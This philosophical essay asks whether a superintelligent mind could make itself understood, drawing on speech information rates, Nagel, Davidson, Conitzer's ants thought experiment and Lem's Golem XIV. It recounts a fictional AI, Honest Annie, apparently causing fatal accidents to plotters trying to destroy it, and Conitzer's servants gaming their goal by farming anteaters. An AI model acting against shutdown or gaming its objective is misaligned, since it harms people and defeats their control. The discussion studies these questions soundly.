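Hutter's other suggestion is that a society could produce so much information that it amounts to none. A library of all possible books contains a cure for every curable disease, but it also contains countless false cures, and finding the right book takes as much knowledge as writing it. Hutter answers this himself by saying that producing one true statement after another, without any priorities, wouldn't be very intelligent. A society of superior minds would presumably be more selective.

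### Five gigabytes in a lifetime

Hutter accepts that insiders might slow down for outsiders and feed them information at the "maximal digestible rate". That rate is low. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, compared 17 languages and found that speech carries about 39 bits per second in all of them. CNRS, in *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, explains that this figure is the number of bits per syllable multiplied by the number of syllables per second. In some languages, guessing the next syllable is like choosing among 32 possibilities, or 5 bits, so a speaker needs nearly eight syllables a second to reach the common rate. In others it is like choosing among 256, or 8 bits, and about five syllables a second are enough.

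Suppose a superior mind talks to someone for 16 hours a day for 50 years, which is about 1.05 billion seconds:

39 bits per second × 1.05 billion seconds ≈ 41 billion bits ≈ 5 gigabytes

That is roughly the capacity of one DVD.

Other ways of measuring give lower rates. Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a language model to estimate how surprising each word was in a large collection of recorded English conversations, given up to about half a minute of earlier talk. "Protein" is a rare word, for example, but a listener can half expect it in a sentence about the benefits of eating fish. Once they allowed for context, the rate fell to about 13 bits per second. They stress that this is an average for unplanned chat, much of it filler, and not a limit on speech.

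*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) reports an even lower estimate by Zheng and Meister, who found typical rates of about 10 bits per second across tasks from typing to memory. Their measure counts only what changes the result of the task, such as a typist's choice of key but not blinking between keystrokes. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes this figure as contested and also gives a range for reading, above which comprehension suffers.

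| Activity | Bits per second | Total over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39 | 5.1 gigabytes |
| Reading | 28 to 45 | 3.7 to 5.9 gigabytes |
| Conversation, allowing for context | 13 | 1.7 gigabytes |
| Typical human tasks | 10 | 1.3 gigabytes |

Even the conversation figure, 1.7 gigabytes, amounts to around 3.4 billion words, since a word carries about 4 bits in Bergey and DeDeo's data. That would fill 34,000 books of 100,000 words each, enough for 340 physics degrees if each degree takes 100 books. A patient teacher could explain a great deal in that many words, especially ideas that are quick to state and cover many cases, such as Newton's laws of motion.

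The limit matters more for knowledge that can't be reduced to general ideas. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Conveying that much information at the rate of speech would take about 200 lifetimes, and the listener would learn nothing from hearing the numbers.

Pictures may not get around the limit on how much people can follow. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the retina sends the brain roughly ten million bits per second, but one estimate puts conscious processing at no more than about 40. A direct connection to the brain might not help much either. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* suggests that the speed at which people form their next thought may not keep pace with the speed of the connection. Hutter expects that if engineers kept adding hardware to a brain, the artificial part would eventually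 do nearly all the thinking, and the person would in effect have become an insider.

These figures limit how much one person can learn in a lifetime. They don't make any particular idea unintelligible, because a listener with unlimited time could receive a message of any length.

### People who never grow past nine

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that people face a barrier to understanding that more time wouldn't remove. In his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*, he considered people with a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk and reason about many things, but they can't understand Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism.

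Nagel then imagined a species for whom this was normal. We could say that some truths were beyond them, and this would still be true if we had never existed. He also imagined beings whose minds compare to ours as ours compare to the nine-year-olds'. They could say the same about us, and it would still be true if they didn't exist. So there may be truths that no human can conceive of, even if no other mind can conceive of them.

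Donald Davidson argued in a 1974 paper, *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, that we can't make sense of a language we could never interpret. Suppose astronomers pick up a series of clicks from space. If they notice that one kind of click always comes just before an eclipse, they have begun to translate. If they can't connect the clicks with anything, they have no more reason to call them speech than to call thunder speech. In Davidson's view, any evidence that we could never interpret the clicks would also be evidence that they weren't language.

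Davidson also imagined a chain of translators in which we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we should wonder whether we had understood them correctly. The same doubt would arise if a moderately superior machine claimed to be in touch with a far superior one whose thoughts it couldn't pass on.

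Partial translation supports Nagel's argument. His nine-year-olds could translate much of what adults say, such as "dinner is ready" or "the bridge is out", so they would have good reason to think that adults speak a language. They could also find evidence that the rest means something. If one adult wrote equations on a slip of paper, and another adult in a distant town read the slip and built a working radio, the nine-year-olds could see that the paper carried useful information, even though they couldn't interpret it.

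Davidson's reply to partial failures of translation was that we can interpret people only by assuming they share most of our beliefs. When part of what they say doesn't fit, we can't always tell whether they have a different concept or just a different opinion. This is a fair point about someone who seems to use the wrong word for a kind of boat, but it doesn't cover the radio builders, because the nine-year-olds have no opinion about electromagnetism that the builders could disagree with.

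However, being able to translate only part of a language doesn't show that we could never understand the rest. People often add words to their languages. English had no word for quarks until the 1960s, and physicists taught people the word by explaining the theory. The only reason Nagel's nine-year-olds can't learn this way is that he stipulates that they never develop. If a superior mind used words we couldn't translate, we would have to take lessons for a long time before we could guess whether we were in the nine-year-olds' position. Nagel shows that a whole community could have permanent limits, but not that ours does, so his argument doesn't help settle the dispute between believers in cognitive closure and believers in universal explainers.

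### Humans who work for ants

People might be able to tell a superior mind what they want without understanding everything it knows, but the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that they could do this well. He expects such a mind to have options that nobody has thought of, and human concepts may fit those options badly. He can't give an example of something no human could think of, so he imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them. He explores this in short fictional memoirs, each based on a different kind of instruction.

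| What the humans may do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tasks that ants recognise, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | Humans never study disease, and an epidemic destroys colonies |
| Whatever brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters | Humans breed anteaters on farms and release them beside colonies in order to spear them |
| Give the ants information, but not act | Humans can tell ants where food is but can't explain infection |
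| Use their own knowledge, but only through actions that ants recognise | Humans lead infected ants away but can't use an antifungal drug |
| Anything that leaves the ant hill as it is | Humans fill planet after planet with laboratories devoted to protecting ants on Earth |
| Whatever ants would want if they understood what humans understand | A council of humans argues over what that is and puts some ants on very fast spaceships |

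The ants don't need to understand how the drug works. If they could ask for fewer ants to die, humans free to act on the request would use the drug, just as a surgeon can end a patient's pain by a method the patient doesn't understand. The anteater farms show the danger of setting a goal without restricting the means.

The last case is harder because the ants have no concept of the result, so they can neither want nor refuse a trip at nearly the speed of light. Conitzer isn't sure it makes sense to ask what they would want if they understood it, since they would first have to become different creatures. The council could decide to give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but he thinks this would reflect the council's values more than the ants'.

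Unlike the ants, people can recognise that a machine might have options they haven't thought of, and can tell it to take no major action that it can't explain. That instruction would rule out the anteater farms if people could understand what the machine proposed. But as in the memoir about the drug, people would also lose any benefit that the machine couldn't explain to them.

Conitzer considers the possibility that there is "not much further to go" beyond human intelligence. In that case, a superintelligence might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one subject after a lifetime of study. With enough effort and help, people could still take a useful part in decisions. He finds it implausible that humans are near a peak, given how recently they appeared. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture let human understanding keep growing.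 But this would be enough only if nothing important were permanently beyond human understanding, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that.

As evidence of a limit, he suggests that physicists still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century. This is weak evidence, because there may be no intuitive picture of the quantum world, in which case a superior mind wouldn't have one either.

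### Golem XIV

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagines Golem XIV, a computer that the American military has handed to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures on humanity and on itself. Lem's *Instructions (for persons participating for the first time in conversations with GOLEM)* tells visitors that Golem thinks more than a million times faster than a person, so a device slows its speech. Usually only a hundredth to a tenth of Golem takes part in a conversation. Slowing its speech makes up for the difference in speed, but Golem claims that its mind also differs from a human mind in kind.

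In its last lecture, Golem asks the audience to imagine a human brain growing like a balloon, to an IQ of 200, 300, 400 and beyond. At certain points the brain enters what Golem calls a zone of silence, where it is too large to work as it used to but can't yet work as the next kind of mind. Evolution can't cross such a zone because animals have to survive at every step. Golem crossed the first zone by dividing itself into two parts, one of which rebuilt the other. It couldn't know in advance whether it would come out, and its predecessor, Golem XIII, got stuck.

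Another machine, Honest Annie, has gone one zone higher. Golem finds her about as hard to communicate with as people find Golem. Golem tells its audience that they understand it "a little" only because it has paused its own growth.

Golem also says that people can "learn without limit, but only in a human way". If so, human knowledge could grow forever and still leave things out, just as someone listing the even numbers will never run out of them and never reach 3. Deutsch's argument therefore requires both that progress be endless and that human explanations be the only kind there is.

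Lem gives a believable reason for the first gap. Insects came to depend on external skeletons early in the history of animals, and according to Golem they have been stuck with them ever since, however many new species they produce. The human brain may be similarly stuck with old design decisions. But this limits what evolution can build in small steps. Engineers can take a machine apart and keep working on a design that fails at first. Golem admits that it doesn't know why the higher zones exist, so the story offers little reason to believe in more than one gap.

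A story also can't contain a thought that its author couldn't have. Lem avoids this problem by having Golem simplify its ideas and keeping Honest Annie almost entirely offstage. Golem doesn't always speak for Lem, who says on his official website that he shares many of its views about how humans came to exist by accident, but not its view that human emotions are redundant.

### Unable to explain or unwilling

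Soon after the last lecture, Golem and Honest Annie fall silent. Their electricity use rises for a few minutes in the middle of the night and then stops. The narrator, who worked with Golem, never finds out whether they moved on to a higher level or destroyed themselves in the attempt.

Before this, Honest Annie had ignored people for a different reason. A group plans to blow up both machines, but its truck's brakes jam, its members fall ill, and finally its explosives go off early and kill four of them. The narrator suspects that Annie caused these accidents. He thinks she treated the plotters the way a person at a desk treats flies, brushing them away and eventually swatting them without wondering about their motives.

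People waiting for an answer couldn't tell whether a mind was unable to explain itself or didn't care to. Golem's own theory suggests that Annie doesn't care to. Golem says that a higher mind can contain a lower mind's picture of the world and communicate through it, as Golem does when it describes the universe as a fire that gravity lit and put out. Annie could presumably talk to people in the same way if she wanted to, so her silence is no evidence that her ideas are unintelligible.

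Explaining something in terms of the listener's picture of the world loses accuracy and detail. A small child can follow a parent who says the sun is a big fire, but the statement is partly wrong, and the child can't tell how much the parent has left out. Golem's audience is in the same position, so they may follow the lecture without understanding what Golem thinks.

### The sixteenth-century pupil

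The narrator of Lem's story doubts that people would gain much from knowledge that arrived too early. He says that alchemists given quantum mechanics would have noticed only that it didn't fit what they already knew, and wouldn't have built atomic bombs or reactors.

Some people draw a more hopeful lesson from a similar example, in which a teacher explains a nuclear bomb to someone from the sixteenth century, who knows about guns but lived before Newton. The teacher could say that metals consist of tiny pieces, and that in one rare metal a piece can break when something even smaller hits it. The break gives off heat and throws out more of the smaller things, which break other pieces. If each break causes two more, the number of breaks doubles each time. The pupil may know doubling from the old puzzle about putting one grain of wheat on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second and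 four on the third. About 80 doublings are enough to break nearly every piece in a kilogram of the metal.

This account leaves out a lot, but the pupil can see why the bomb is so powerful, and that a small lump of the metal doesn't explode because too many of the small things escape from it. Although the bomb would have astonished him, he could learn the rest with several years of lessons. A superior mind's inventions might also astonish people at first but be understandable with enough teaching.

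Unlike the pupil, the alchemists receive a finished theory without a teacher who starts from what they know, and the narrator expects them to build something with it. Even if they understood the bomb, they could not build it, because that takes mines, factories and thousands of trained workers, which nobody in the sixteenth century had.

Most people in 1600 couldn't read and knew little arithmetic, mostly because they lacked schooling. Many physicists today have grandparents or great-grandparents who never learned to read, which suggests that a few generations of education can close such a gap.

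A more serious limit is that the pupil and his teacher have the same kind of brain. The example shows that people can close a very large gap in knowledge, but not what would happen if the teacher could form concepts that the pupil couldn't. Someone who expects a superior mind to be unintelligible can say that people would be more like Nagel's nine-year-olds or Conitzer's ants. Answering that objection would take lessons from a mind that actually was superior. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas had a few such lessons, but only in one game and from a teacher that couldn't answer questions.

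People may also be able to learn something but not in time for it to help. A sixteenth-century army facing an opponent with nuclear weapons would have lost long before any of its soldiers could learn the physics behind them.
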